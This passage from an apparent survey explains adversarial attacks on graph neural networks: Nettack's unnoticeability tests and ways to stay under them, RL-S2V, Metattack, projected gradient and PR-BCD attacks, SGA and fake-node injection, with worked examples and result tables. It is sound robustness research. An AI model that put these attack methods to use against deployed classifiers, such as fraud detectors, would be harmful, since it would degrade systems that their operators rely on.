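For l(both), the attacker pools the degrees of the two graphs and fits a single exponent. If the graphs have identical degrees, Λ is zero. Bessi (2015) proposed this comparison in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* to test, for example, whether likes on Facebook posts and on YouTube videos follow the same power law. If two samples follow the same power law, Λ should follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

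Statisticians normally conclude that two samples come from different distributions when Λ exceeds 3.84, which happens 5% of the time even if they come from the same one. Zügner and colleagues allow a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004, a value that two samples from the same distribution would exceed 95% of the time. They reason that someone guarding a graph would rather investigate many false alarms than miss a real attack. The limit is strict enough to reject two samples of 100,000 values that Bessi drew from the same power law as a demonstration, for which Λ was 0.0065.

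The 95% figure, however, assumes two independent samples, and an altered graph is an edited copy of the original. Its Λ starts at zero and grows with each change, so 0.004 limits how much the attacker may change the degree distribution but has no exact meaning as a probability. The approximation for α is valid when the minimum degree is large, but GreatX, an open-source library that includes Nettack, sets the minimum degree to 2. The likelihood formula is also for a power law with exponent α + 1, while the formula for estimating α is for one with exponent α.

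The version of the paper in the KDD proceedings mistakenly has a plus sign before (α + 1) instead of a minus sign, which Zügner and colleagues later corrected in an erratum on their website. The mistake may come from Bessi, whose log-likelihood has the same plus sign although the likelihood he starts from implies a minus.

To see roughly how much the test permits, suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes with at least two links each, the average ln d of those nodes is 1.35, and the target has four links. The attacker links the target to other nodes that also have four links.

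| Links added | Λ with the minus sign | Λ with the plus sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0043 |
| 6 | 0.0039 | 0.0088 |
| 7 | 0.0051 | 0.0114 |

The test lets the attacker add six links with the correct sign, taking the target from four links to ten, but only three with the wrong sign. The main filter in GreatX has the minus sign, but a second version for a different data format still has the plus sign.

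Λ is also roughly inversely proportional to the size of the graph. In a graph with 2,000 such nodes, the same six links would give only 0.002. The test covers the whole graph, so passing it is little evidence that the target itself looks normal. Because the test depends only on n and R, an attacker can also offset added links by deleting links elsewhere. In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether passing such a test makes an attack unnoticeable in any useful sense.

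The test restrained the attack in practice. When Zügner and colleagues made up to 200 edge changes without it, Λ kept rising. The test also takes little compute, because changing one edge affects the degrees of only two nodes, so the attacker can update n and R, and from them α, l and Λ, in constant time. However, the attacker must recheck the list of permitted edges in every round, because each change moves the graph closer to the limit or further from it.

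### Keeping the words plausible

Zügner and colleagues decided against applying a similar test to the number of papers that contain each word, because such counts miss the most obvious sign of tampering, which is a pair of words that never appear together anywhere else. They check for these pairs instead.

It starts with a second graph, in which the nodes are words. Two words share an edge if at least one paper in the original data contains both. Now imagine picking one of the paper's own words at random and moving from it to a random neighbour in the word graph. The probability of landing on word i is

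p(i) = (1/|S|) Σ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ

where S is the set of words originally in the paper, the sum runs over the words j in S, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j have appeared together and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of words that j has appeared with. The attacker may add word i only if p(i) is more than half of the largest possible value, which a word reaches if it has appeared with every word in the paper.

For example, suppose a paper contains three words. "Bayesian" has appeared with 20 other words, "inference" with 50 and "model" with 500. Their contributions 1/dⱼ are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.002, which add up to 0.072, so a new word needs more than half of that, 0.036. (The factor 1/3 cancels.) A word that has appeared only with "Bayesian" gets 0.05 and passes, while one that has appeared with "inference" and "model" but not "Bayesian" gets 0.022 and fails. Specialised words therefore count for much more than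 common ones. This is reasonable because appearing alongside a word like "model" is hardly evidence that a new word belongs in the paper.

The attacker may always remove a word, since this cannot create a new pair. The test uses only the original data, so the attacker can work out the permitted words for each node once, before the first round.

Zügner and colleagues listed the ten words that Nettack changed most often in each class of Cora-ML. Without the test, the list for neural networks papers included "david", which no paper in that class contained, and "efforts", which two did. With the test, it included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which appeared in at least 25 papers of the class. These are much harder to spot in an abstract on machine learning. For papers on probabilistic models, however, the permitted words included some that were rare in the class, such as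 "reported", which appeared in one paper, and "difference" and "expressed", which appeared in two each. These are ordinary words, but the test does not check whether a word is common in the target's field.

### What later papers run under the name Nettack

Nettack is still in regular use. Ngo and colleagues include it in their benchmark, and *TrustGLM* (2025) uses it to attack large language models that take graphs as part of their input. But it is not always used in full. *TrustGLM* lets it change only edges, and GreatX turns feature changes off by default.

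GreatX also forbids the attacker from deleting a node's last link, a rule the 2018 paper does not state. In the worked example, the attacker could not delete 0–1, because that would leave node 1 with no links. The attacker would have to add 0–3 instead, and node 0 would keep its correct class with a margin of 0.090.

The two versions also choose attacker nodes differently in the influencer attack. Zügner and colleagues chose five at random from the target's neighbourhood. GreatX ranks the target's neighbours by how far the margin would fall if each lost its link to the target, and takes the top five. If there are fewer than five neighbours, it adds nodes from elsewhere in the graph. An attacker who can choose which nodes to control is stronger than one given a random selection, so influencer results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

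## 2018: what the first attacks showed

Nettack computes its changes on a surrogate model. To test whether they also fool a real GCN, Zügner and colleagues trained new models on the altered graphs and counted how often those models still classified the target correctly.

### How Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" tested its attack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. In each graph 20% of the nodes had labels, half for training the surrogate model and half for deciding when to stop training. The paper repeated the experiment on five random splits. Each split had 40 targets, chosen from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 at random.

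Each attack targeted one node and produced a separate altered graph. The budget was the target's degree plus 2 changes, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. Zügner and colleagues trained each model ten times on each altered graph, so every attack figure below is based on 200 targets and 2,000 trained models.

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" compares Nettack with two simpler direct attacks that change only edges. The gradient attack adapts the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, using the gradient to choose which edges to add or remove. The random attack links the target to random nodes from other classes, so it uses some knowledge of the labels to avoid unhelpful links.

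Besides the GCN, the tests covered Column Networks and DeepWalk. Like the GCN, Column Networks combine a node's features with those of its neighbours, but they use a different architecture. DeepWalk ignores features and labels and learns a vector for each node from random walks through the graph. A logistic regression then predicts the class from that vector.

| Graph and model | Clean | Nettack | Gradient | Random | Nettack, influencer |
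|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
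| PolBlogs, Column Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The values are the share of correct classifications, so lower means a stronger attack. They come from the KDD paper, except that the clean values for Column Networks and DeepWalk are switched here because the paper seems to have swapped them. In the paper's order, the influencer attack would have raised DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs from 0.63 to 0.91. Slides and a poster by Zügner and colleagues also fit the order used here, with the slides listing 83.8% for DeepWalk on the original Cora-ML graph. The clean value for Column Networks on PolBlogs is uncertain because the researchers' 2019 summary lists 0.82 instead of 0.63.

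### How much damage the attacks did

With the full budget, the direct attack worked on nearly every target. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified the targets correctly 90% of the time when trained on the clean graph and 1% of the time when retrained on the attacked graph. The surrogate was evidently close enough to the GCN for the attack to transfer.

With the same budget, the random attack left the GCN correct 61% of the time on Cora-ML, so most of the damage came from the choice of changes. On PolBlogs, however, random links did more harm than the gradient attack, probably because PolBlogs has only two classes and every false link pulls the target toward the same wrong class. On Cora-ML, the false neighbours belong to six wrong classes, so their effects partly cancel out.

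DeepWalk's accuracy fell almost as much as the GCN's, although DeepWalk uses neither graph convolutions nor node features, so Nettack exploits more than a quirk of the GCN's formula. Column Networks were more robust, but they still misclassified at least 80% of the target nodes on the two citation graphs.

The influencer attack was much weaker. It lowered the GCN's accuracy by 23 points on Cora-ML, 26 on Citeseer and 7 on PolBlogs. A quarter of the targets had been chosen for their low margins, so much of the drop on the citation graphs may come from nodes that the GCN had barely classified correctly. On PolBlogs, where the average blog has 27 links, five attacker nodes make up a small part of a typical neighbourhood. The targets that survived may still be vulnerable, because the attack's greedy search can miss a set of changes that would have worked.

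### The size of the budget

A budget of degree plus 2 is generous. For a paper with three citation links it allows five changes, enough to delete all three and add two false ones. It also grows with the target's degree, which affects how to read the results for different degrees:

| Target's degree | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
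| After Nettack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

High-degree targets were slightly harder to attack, but the attacker was allowed 152 changes for a target with 150 links. The table therefore does not show that a few false links can change such a node's predicted class. Retests in 2026 examined high-degree nodes again.

Nettack also works with a smaller budget. In the 2022 textbook *Graph Neural Networks*, Günnemann reports a test on Cora-ML that limited the attacker to half as many changes as the target had links, rounded down, and didn't allow any node to be left without links. For a paper with four links, the attacker could make two changes instead of six. Nettack still changed almost every node's prediction, and the influencer attack changed a large fraction. The test was easier in one respect, because it used evasion attacks.

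### Edges, words and gradients

Zügner and colleagues compared edge changes with word changes by running Nettack on the Cora-ML surrogate with only one kind allowed at a time. Changing edges lowered the margin more than changing words did. Allowing both was most effective, causing a misclassification after about three changes on average.

This also affects the comparison with the gradient attack, which could not change words. On Cora-ML, the GCN was correct 3% of the time after the gradient attack and 1% after Nettack, a small gap that Nettack's ability to change words could explain. On PolBlogs, where the blogs have no word features, the gap is far larger, 41% against 6%. The PolBlogs result is therefore better evidence that following gradients is a poor way to choose edges.

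Gradients can overstate the effect of an edge, as the earlier example showed, and they can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a target has no links and its own words give the correct class a lead of 1, while a candidate neighbour has three links and a lead of 1.8 for the same class. The model again has one round of mixing and no ReLU.

| | From the target's own words | From the neighbour | Margin |
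|---|---|---|---|
| Before the link | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After the link, estimated from the gradient | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the link, true value | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.07 |

The estimate extends the slope at zero to a full link. The target's own weight falls steeply at zero, so its estimated weight at a full link is 0, but its true weight is 1/2. An attacker following the gradient would add this link expecting to lower the margin, but would raise it instead.

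### Attackers who see part of the graph

Zügner and colleagues also tested attackers with limited knowledge. They gave Nettack only part of the Cora-ML graph, made up of the target, its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on up to a set size. Nettack trained its surrogate on that part alone. The researchers then copied Nettack's changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

A direct attack still did serious damage when the attacker saw only 10% of the graph, although it needed fewer changes when the attacker saw all of it. This isn't very surprising, because 10% of Cora-ML is 281 papers, which probably include everything within two links of a typical target, the range that matters most to a two-layer GCN. For the influencer attack, the attacker had to make more changes and see about 75% of the graph.

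### RL-S2V: learning to attack from predicted labels

Dai and colleagues' main attack, RL-S2V, has to query the operator's model while the attack is learning, unlike Nettack, but it uses only the model's predicted class.

RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program changes one edge at a time until its budget runs out. It gets a reward only at the end, which is 1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't. From many such attempts it learns a function Q that estimates the final reward each possible change will lead to, and it makes the change with the highest estimate.

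Scoring every pair of nodes would be too slow, so Dai and colleagues split each choice into two steps. The program first picks one end of the edge and then the other:

Q₁(s, u) = max over v of Q₂(s, u, v)

Here s is the current graph together with the target, and Q₂ is the estimated reward for changing the edge between u and v. The value of a first node is the value of the best edge it could be part of. On Cora, choosing the two nodes one at a time requires about 5,400 scores per change instead of 3.7 million. Both functions are themselves graph neural networks, of a type called structure2vec (the "S2V" in the name), so one trained attacker can work on targets that were not in its training data.

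"Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data" compared RL-S2V with three other methods. A genetic algorithm, which requires the model's confidence scores, keeps a population of 100 altered graphs and combines the most damaging ones over ten rounds. A gradient attack requires full access to the model. The simplest method changes edges at random.

In the node classification tests, the attacker could only delete one edge, within two links of the target node. The model was a GCN with fixed weights. There were so few options that Dai and colleagues could also try every permitted deletion to find the worst possible result under these rules. Three of their graphs were the usual citation networks. The fourth, Finance, covers one day of e-commerce transactions. Its 2.4 million nodes are buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the model had to identify abnormal transactions.

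| GCN accuracy (%) | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Gradient | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.7 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| RL-S2V | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Every deletion tried | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

About one in eight of the GCN's correct classifications of Cora papers depended on a single nearby link. This figure can't be compared directly with Nettack's results, because Nettack could make several changes, add links and edit words.

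RL-S2V came within about a point of the worst case on every graph, but the gradient attack did too on the three citation graphs. Gradients seem good enough for choosing one existing edge to delete, even if they are unreliable for adding edges. Trying every deletion near the target is also simpler than training a program to choose one, if the attacker can query the model freely.

RL-S2V still worked when the attacker could no longer query the model, which is the stronger argument for it. On a second set of targets, it caused between 55% and 93% of the accuracy loss that the best deletions could cause. On Cora, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% for random deletions and 70.8% for the best ones. RL-S2V could therefore learn patterns in the GCN's mistakes from one set of nodes and exploit them on another.

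If the attacker could change two edges, the best choices lowered accuracy to 60% or less. Dai and colleagues did not consider this a fair attack, because a typical paper has so few links that losing two might change its true class.

They avoided this difficulty in a separate test on classifying whole graphs, where a model had to count the disconnected parts of artificial networks. The true answer was known, and the attacker could only make changes that preserved it. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of a model with five rounds of mixing from 97.9% to 49.5%. The gradient attack lowered it only to 75.5%, probably because the model pools all its nodes into one vector, which makes the gradients for different edges similar.

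According to the 2024 survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, the 2021 method ReWatt outperformed RL-S2V, partly because it better balanced adding and removing edges. Another later method adds whole nodes, such as fake accounts, instead of changing existing edges.

### Which links Nettack adds and removes

Since the same changes fooled several models, harmful links might have something in common. Zügner and colleagues looked for such patterns in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), an extended version of their paper. They restricted Nettack to adding or removing the target's own edges, then compared the nodes it connected to or disconnected from the target with all the nodes in the graph.

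According to Günnemann's summary, Nettack tends to link the target to low-degree nodes at the edge of the graph, with features unlike the target's. Linking to low-degree nodes is consistent with the GCN's formula, which gives such neighbours more weight. *Structack* (2021), a later study of attacks that use only the graph's structure, also derives this weighting effect. Linking to dissimilar nodes is also unsurprising on graphs with high homophily.

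The nodes that Nettack disconnects from the target tend to have many links. This is weaker evidence of a pattern, because Nettack can only disconnect the target's neighbours, and neighbours have more links on average than nodes picked at random.

Zügner and colleagues tested whether the patterns were general by training a model to predict from these properties how harmful a change would be, then using it to attack graphs it had not been trained on. It often found effective changes without knowledge of the GCN, but was less effective than Nettack. Günnemann cautions that the patterns come from Nettack alone. A defence that looks for links to dissimilar nodes may stop Nettack but miss an attack that chooses its links differently.

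### Small graphs and undefended models

Nettack's largest test graph had 2,810 nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that small graphs remained the norm for several years. Among the first experiments, only the Finance graph was large. The best single edge deletion there lowered the GCN's accuracy by only about 3.5 points, compared with 8 to 10 on the citation graphs. One deletion is too mild a test to show whether large graphs are safer.

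The models also had almost no defences. Dai and colleagues tried one that needed little extra computation. They deleted random edges at every training step so that the GCN would rely less on any single link. On Cora, this raised accuracy under RL-S2V from 71.2% to 72.8%, but it also raised accuracy without an attack from 81.0% to 81.7%, so the drop caused by the attack shrank by only about one percentage point. Zügner and colleagues tested no defences and left more robust models to future work.

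## From 2019: attacks on whole graphs, on large graphs and through added nodes

Nettack changes the prediction for one node at a time. An attacker who wants to make a model useless has to lower its accuracy across the whole graph, with one budget shared among thousands of nodes. Two groups published such attacks in 2019. Later work extended them to graphs with millions of nodes, and to attackers who can add nodes but can't edit existing ones.

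### Metattack: differentiating through training

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presented the first global poisoning attack on node classification, now usually called Metattack. Metattack calculates how changing each edge would affect the surrogate's weights, whereas Nettack avoids the bilevel problem by keeping those weights fixed.

The attacker wants the model to have a high loss on the unlabelled nodes after training. The attacker doesn't know their true labels, so it trains a surrogate, again a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, on the clean graph and uses the surrogate's predictions as labels. Let L_atk be the loss on these nodes and L_train the ordinary training loss.

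Suppose first that training is a single step of gradient descent with learning rate α, from starting weights θ₀:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∂L_train(θ₀, A)/∂θ

After this step the attacker's loss is L_atk(θ₁, A). The adjacency matrix affects it directly, because the model uses A to mix features when it makes predictions, and indirectly, because A has shaped θ₁. The chain rule gives both parts:

dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ₁)(dθ₁/dA)

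The starting weights do not depend on the graph, so

dθ₁/dA = −α ∂²L_train(θ₀, A)/∂A∂θ

The whole sum is the meta-gradient. An evasion attack would use only the first term, because the weights no longer change.

A model with a single weight w shows why the second term matters. Let w start at 0 and α be 0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, the loss is half the squared error, and mixing adds the features of linked papers to a paper's own. A labelled paper and an unlabelled paper elsewhere in the graph both have feature 1 and should get a score of 1. The attacker considers linking the labelled paper to a third paper with feature −1. If the link has strength a, the labelled paper's mixed feature is 1 − a, and one training step gives w = 0.5(1 − a).

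Without the link, w becomes 0.5 and the unlabelled paper scores 0.5, but with the link w stays at 0 and the model learns nothing. The first term of the meta-gradient is zero because the link is far from the unlabelled paper. The second is (0.5 − 1) × (−0.5) = 0.25, and its positive sign is correct, since adding the link would raise the loss.

Real training takes many steps, and each one starts from weights that already depend on the graph. The attacker therefore carries the derivative along:

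dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α d/dA [∂L_train(θₜ, A)/∂θ]

Zügner and Günnemann used 100 steps. The result is one number for every pair of nodes, and the attacker reverses its sign for pairs that already share an edge, since those edges can only be removed. The attacker then adds or removes the edge between the pair with the highest number, provided the change passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without links. After each change, the attacker restarts training from new random weights and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

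### What Metattack did to accuracy

The table gives the accuracy of GCNs trained on the altered graphs, with labels for 10% of the nodes.

| Edges changed | Cora-ML (%) | Citeseer (%) | PolBlogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 71.5 | 93.6 |
| 1% | 83.0 | 70.8 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 75.5 | 65.4 | 77.5 |
| 10% | 65.5 | 61.4 | 73.9 |

On the two citation graphs, changing 1% of the edges had almost no effect. On Cora-ML, changing 5% (399 changes) caused about 200 extra mistakes, or one for every two changes.

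The training term accounts for most of the damage. When Zügner and Günnemann ignored the effect of the graph on the weights and followed the ordinary gradient, the same number of changes (399) left Cora-ML accuracy at 82.8%. A random attack called DICE left it slightly lower, at 82.0%. DICE uses the true class of every node to remove links within classes and add links between them. About 87% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were also of these two kinds, so most of its advantage must come from which nodes it picks. Zügner and Günnemann looked for a pattern in the added links but found only a slight preference for nodes that were far apart and had few links.

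In another test, they changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges and ran the model trained on each version of the graph on the other version. The model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The model trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. The changed edges harmed the model during training, so an operator who reversed the changes afterwards would gain little without retraining.

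Zügner and Günnemann also compared the GCN with a logistic regression that used only the words of each paper. The GCN was more accurate on the clean Citeseer graph but less accurate after Metattack had changed 5% of the edges, so the operator would have done better to ignore the links. Column Networks also fell below the logistic regression but still classified 67.8% of papers correctly, so the logistic regression's accuracy must have been between about 68% and 71.5%. The clean links had therefore added less than four points, and a small loss of accuracy was enough to cancel that benefit.

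The attack was much weaker when the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes. With 10% changes, the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 78.8%, compared with 65.5% when the attacker saw everything, and its accuracy on Citeseer hardly changed.

### The projected gradient attack

Metattack changes one edge at a time and never revises an earlier change. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adjust all the possible changes at once. They give every pair of nodes a number s, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair, adding or removing its edge, and 0 if the pair stays as it is. They then relax the problem by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, so that an edge can be partly present. The relaxed problem has ordinary gradients, which the attacker can follow in small steps.

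Each step may push the values outside the permitted range or over the budget. The attacker then projects them back by replacing them with the closest values that satisfy both limits. Xu and colleagues prove that this only requires subtracting the same amount μ from every value, then setting negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Suppose the budget is one change and four pairs have the values 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 after a step. With μ = 0.45, they become 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which add up to the budget of 1.

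After 200 such steps, the attacker treats the values as probabilities and draws 20 discrete graphs. In the example, a draw contains only the first flip 56% of the time, only the second 6%, both 19% and neither 19%. The attacker discards draws that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a GCN with fixed weights. They also built a version for poisoning, the min-max attack, which alternates between an attack step and training steps. The table gives the GCN's accuracy when the attacker could change 5% of the edges, with cross-entropy as the attack loss for the projected gradient and min-max attacks.

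| Attack | Cora, fixed weights (%) | Citeseer, fixed weights (%) | Cora, retrained (%) | Citeseer, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 71.1 | | |
| DICE | 81.1 | 70.2 | | |
| Metattack | 77.3 | 68.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| Greedy gradient | 74.8 | 65.4 | | |
| Projected gradient | 72.0 | 64.0 | | |
| Min-max | 73.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 62.5 |

The projected gradient attack did the most damage to models with fixed weights. Metattack did less damage to them than even the greedy gradient attack, as expected, because it targets training. When the model could retrain, Metattack and the min-max attack did about equal damage. Xu and colleagues warn that their retraining procedure may itself produce poor weights, so it may account for some of the accuracy loss in the last two columns.

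### The gap between relaxed and discrete solutions

Real graphs have no partly present edges, so the relaxed solution can look more damaging than any change the attacker can make. This can happen with the theory paper from the earlier worked example. Its margin was 0.50, and a link to an unconnected neural networks paper lowered it to −0.19. Now suppose there are several such unconnected papers and the budget is still one change.

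| How the attacker spends one change | Margin |
|---|---|
| One full link | −0.19 |
| Two links of strength 0.5 | −0.28 |
| Ten links of strength 0.1 | −0.41 |

Weak links look better because they hardly raise the new neighbour's degree, so they carry more weight relative to their strength. An attacker following the gradient therefore spreads the budget across weak links. When the attacker draws a discrete graph from the two half-links, there is a 25% chance of no link, which leaves the margin at 0.50, and a 25% chance of two, which exceeds the budget. The best permitted result is a single link, with a margin of −0.19.

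Drawing 20 graphs and keeping the best one reduces this loss but can't remove it. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on the discrete graphs, so their results already include the loss from rounding, but they don't report how large it was. Geisler and colleagues recommend that anyone using such an attack monitor the gap. A defended model may seem robust only because the attack lost its strength in the final step.

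### Why these attacks fail on large graphs

Metattack and the projected gradient attack both need a gradient for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge, because the attacker may want to add one. In ogbn-arxiv, a graph of papers, the edges fit into 23 MB, but there are about 14 billion pairs of nodes. Storing one four-byte number per pair takes about 57 GB, and the full matrix, which holds every pair twice, takes 115 GB.

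The attack has to store intermediate results as well as the matrix. For PubMed, Geisler and colleagues put the dense matrix at 1.6 GB and the memory for an attack at around 20 GB, nearly twice the capacity of their 11 GB graphics card. Zügner and Günnemann had also found that Metattack could handle at most about 20,000 nodes on ordinary hardware. They could attack PubMed only with an approximation that adds up the gradients from each training step without tracing how one step affects the next. Changing 5% of the edges this way lowered the GCN's accuracy on PubMed from 86.2% to 83.6%.

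Geisler and colleagues solved the memory problem with projected randomised block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD. The attacker works on a small random block of pairs and keeps replacing the useless ones:

1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random and set their values to 0.
2. Calculate the gradient for these pairs only, take a step and project the values back onto the budget.
3. Replace every pair whose value is 0 with a new random pair. If more than half the pairs have values above 0, replace the lower half of the block instead.
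4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the values.
5. Draw discrete graphs from the final values, as in the projected gradient attack.

The memory needed now depends on b instead of on the square of the number of nodes. In an attack of 500 rounds with a block of a million pairs, at most 3.5% of the pairs in ogbn-arxiv would ever enter the block. The attack still works, probably because many different false links do similar damage and the attacker needs only some of them. On Cora-ML, with 10% of the edges changed, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and the dense attack lowered it to 66.2%. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where more rounds could partly make up for a small block. Training and attacking a model on ogbn-arxiv took less than two minutes in total.

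On ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products in an online shop, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what an ordinary neural network achieves without the graph. But 2% of the edges is more than a million, and the attacker knew the model's weights and all the labels. Few real attackers could carry out this worst-case attack.

The same method can also poison training. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines random blocks with a projected gradient attack on the training process, for an attacker who changes the graph both before and after training.

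### Spending the budget on the right nodes

Geisler and colleagues noticed that an attack could keep raising the cross-entropy loss while the model's accuracy stayed the same or recovered, because the attack used its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified.

The cause is easiest to see with two classes. Let m be the classification margin, measured on the scores before the softmax. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and as the margin falls, the loss rises at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m). This rate is close to 1 for a node that is already badly misclassified and close to 0 for one that is correctly classified by a wide margin. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore favors changes that make wrong predictions even more wrong.

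Geisler and colleagues proposed using −tanh(m) as the loss instead. Its rate, 1 − tanh²(m), is highest at a margin of zero and falls off on both sides. The table compares this loss with cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss and masked cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner loss, from earlier work on images, counts the margin only while the node is correctly classified. Masked cross-entropy is cross-entropy limited to correctly classified nodes. The last column gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after a dense projected gradient attack on 10% of the edges.

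| Loss | m = 3 | m = 1 | m = 0.1 | m = −1 | m = −3 | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 72.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 73.6 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 66.2 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss wastes no budget on nodes that are already misclassified, but it rewards an attack on a node far from the decision boundary as much as one on a node close to it. Masked cross-entropy did worse here than ordinary cross-entropy, although its shape seems right, because of the projection step. In every round, the projection subtracts μ from all the values, and an edge flip keeps its value only if the gradient pushes it back up. Masked cross-entropy gives no further push once a node is misclassified, so the flips that fooled the model shrink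 until the node is classified correctly again, and the node goes back and forth across the boundary. The tanh margin loss keeps pushing for a while after the prediction has changed, which leaves the node misclassified by a safe margin.

A greedy attack never undoes a flip, so it doesn't have this problem. With the same budget, a greedy attack lowered accuracy to 64.1% using masked cross-entropy and to 73.6% using ordinary cross-entropy. The tanh margin isn't always the best loss for projected gradients either, since cross-entropy was slightly stronger against some of the defended models. Still, changing only the loss made a difference of several points of accuracy, and the global attacks published before 2021 mostly used the weaker losses, so robustness figures based on those attacks are probably too optimistic.

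### Attacking one node in a large graph

A targeted attack can save memory in a simpler way, because a two-layer GCN classifies the target using only the part of the graph near it. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced SGA, an attack that uses this property. The attacker extracts the subgraph within two links of the target, adds a set of possible new links, and repeatedly flips the edge with the largest gradient. The surrogate model is essentially the same as Nettack's. On PubMed, SGA was up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks and up to 5,753 times faster in influencer attacks.

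Li and colleagues also scale the surrogate's scores to make it less confident, because an overconfident surrogate produces very small gradients. If it gives the target's class a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about 0.0001 times its largest possible size, and the attacker can hardly tell which edges are worth changing.

Geisler and colleagues compared SGA with a targeted version of PR-BCD. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN with fixed weights misclassified when the budget was a quarter, a half or all of the target's degree.

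| Graph | PR-BCD, quarter | PR-BCD, half | PR-BCD, all | SGA, quarter | SGA, half | SGA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 38 | 65 | 96 | 36 | 51 | 82 |
| Citeseer | 42 | 66 | 85 | 34 | 50 | 72 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 92 | 100 | 100 | 58 | 90 | 98 |

PR-BCD had the advantage of working on the GCN itself, while SGA worked on a surrogate. When the attacker changed the graph before training, with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, the two methods gave almost the same result on Cora-ML, 46% for PR-BCD and 47% for SGA.

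These results suggest that large graphs are more fragile than small ones, since changes equal to a quarter of the target's links were enough to fool the GCN on 92% of ogbn-arxiv targets. Part of the difference may come from the budget. An average ogbn-arxiv paper has about 14 links, so the budget allows three changes, while on Cora-ML it usually allows only one. Geisler and colleagues found similar fragility in PPRGo, a model that replaces repeated mixing with a single weighted sum over the most relevant nodes. On a citation graph with 111 million papers, they changed around 90% of the undefended model's predictions with the same budget.

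### Adding nodes instead of editing them

All these attacks assume the attacker can change links between existing nodes. In a citation network, this would often mean rewriting the reference list of a published paper. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *TDGIA* that publishing fake papers is much easier. Since a GCN ignores the direction of citations, a fake paper becomes a neighbour of every genuine paper it cites. The same reasoning applies to a shop or social network where anyone can open an account.

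Early node injection attacks poisoned the training data. In 2020, the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, posed injection as an evasion problem. Hundreds of teams could each add up to 500 papers to a citation network of about 660,000, but could not change the existing links or features. They did not know the models they were attacking or the labels of the 50,000 target papers.

The attacker has to decide which papers each fake one cites and what features it has. TDGIA makes these decisions separately. It first ranks the target papers by how easily a new neighbour could influence them:

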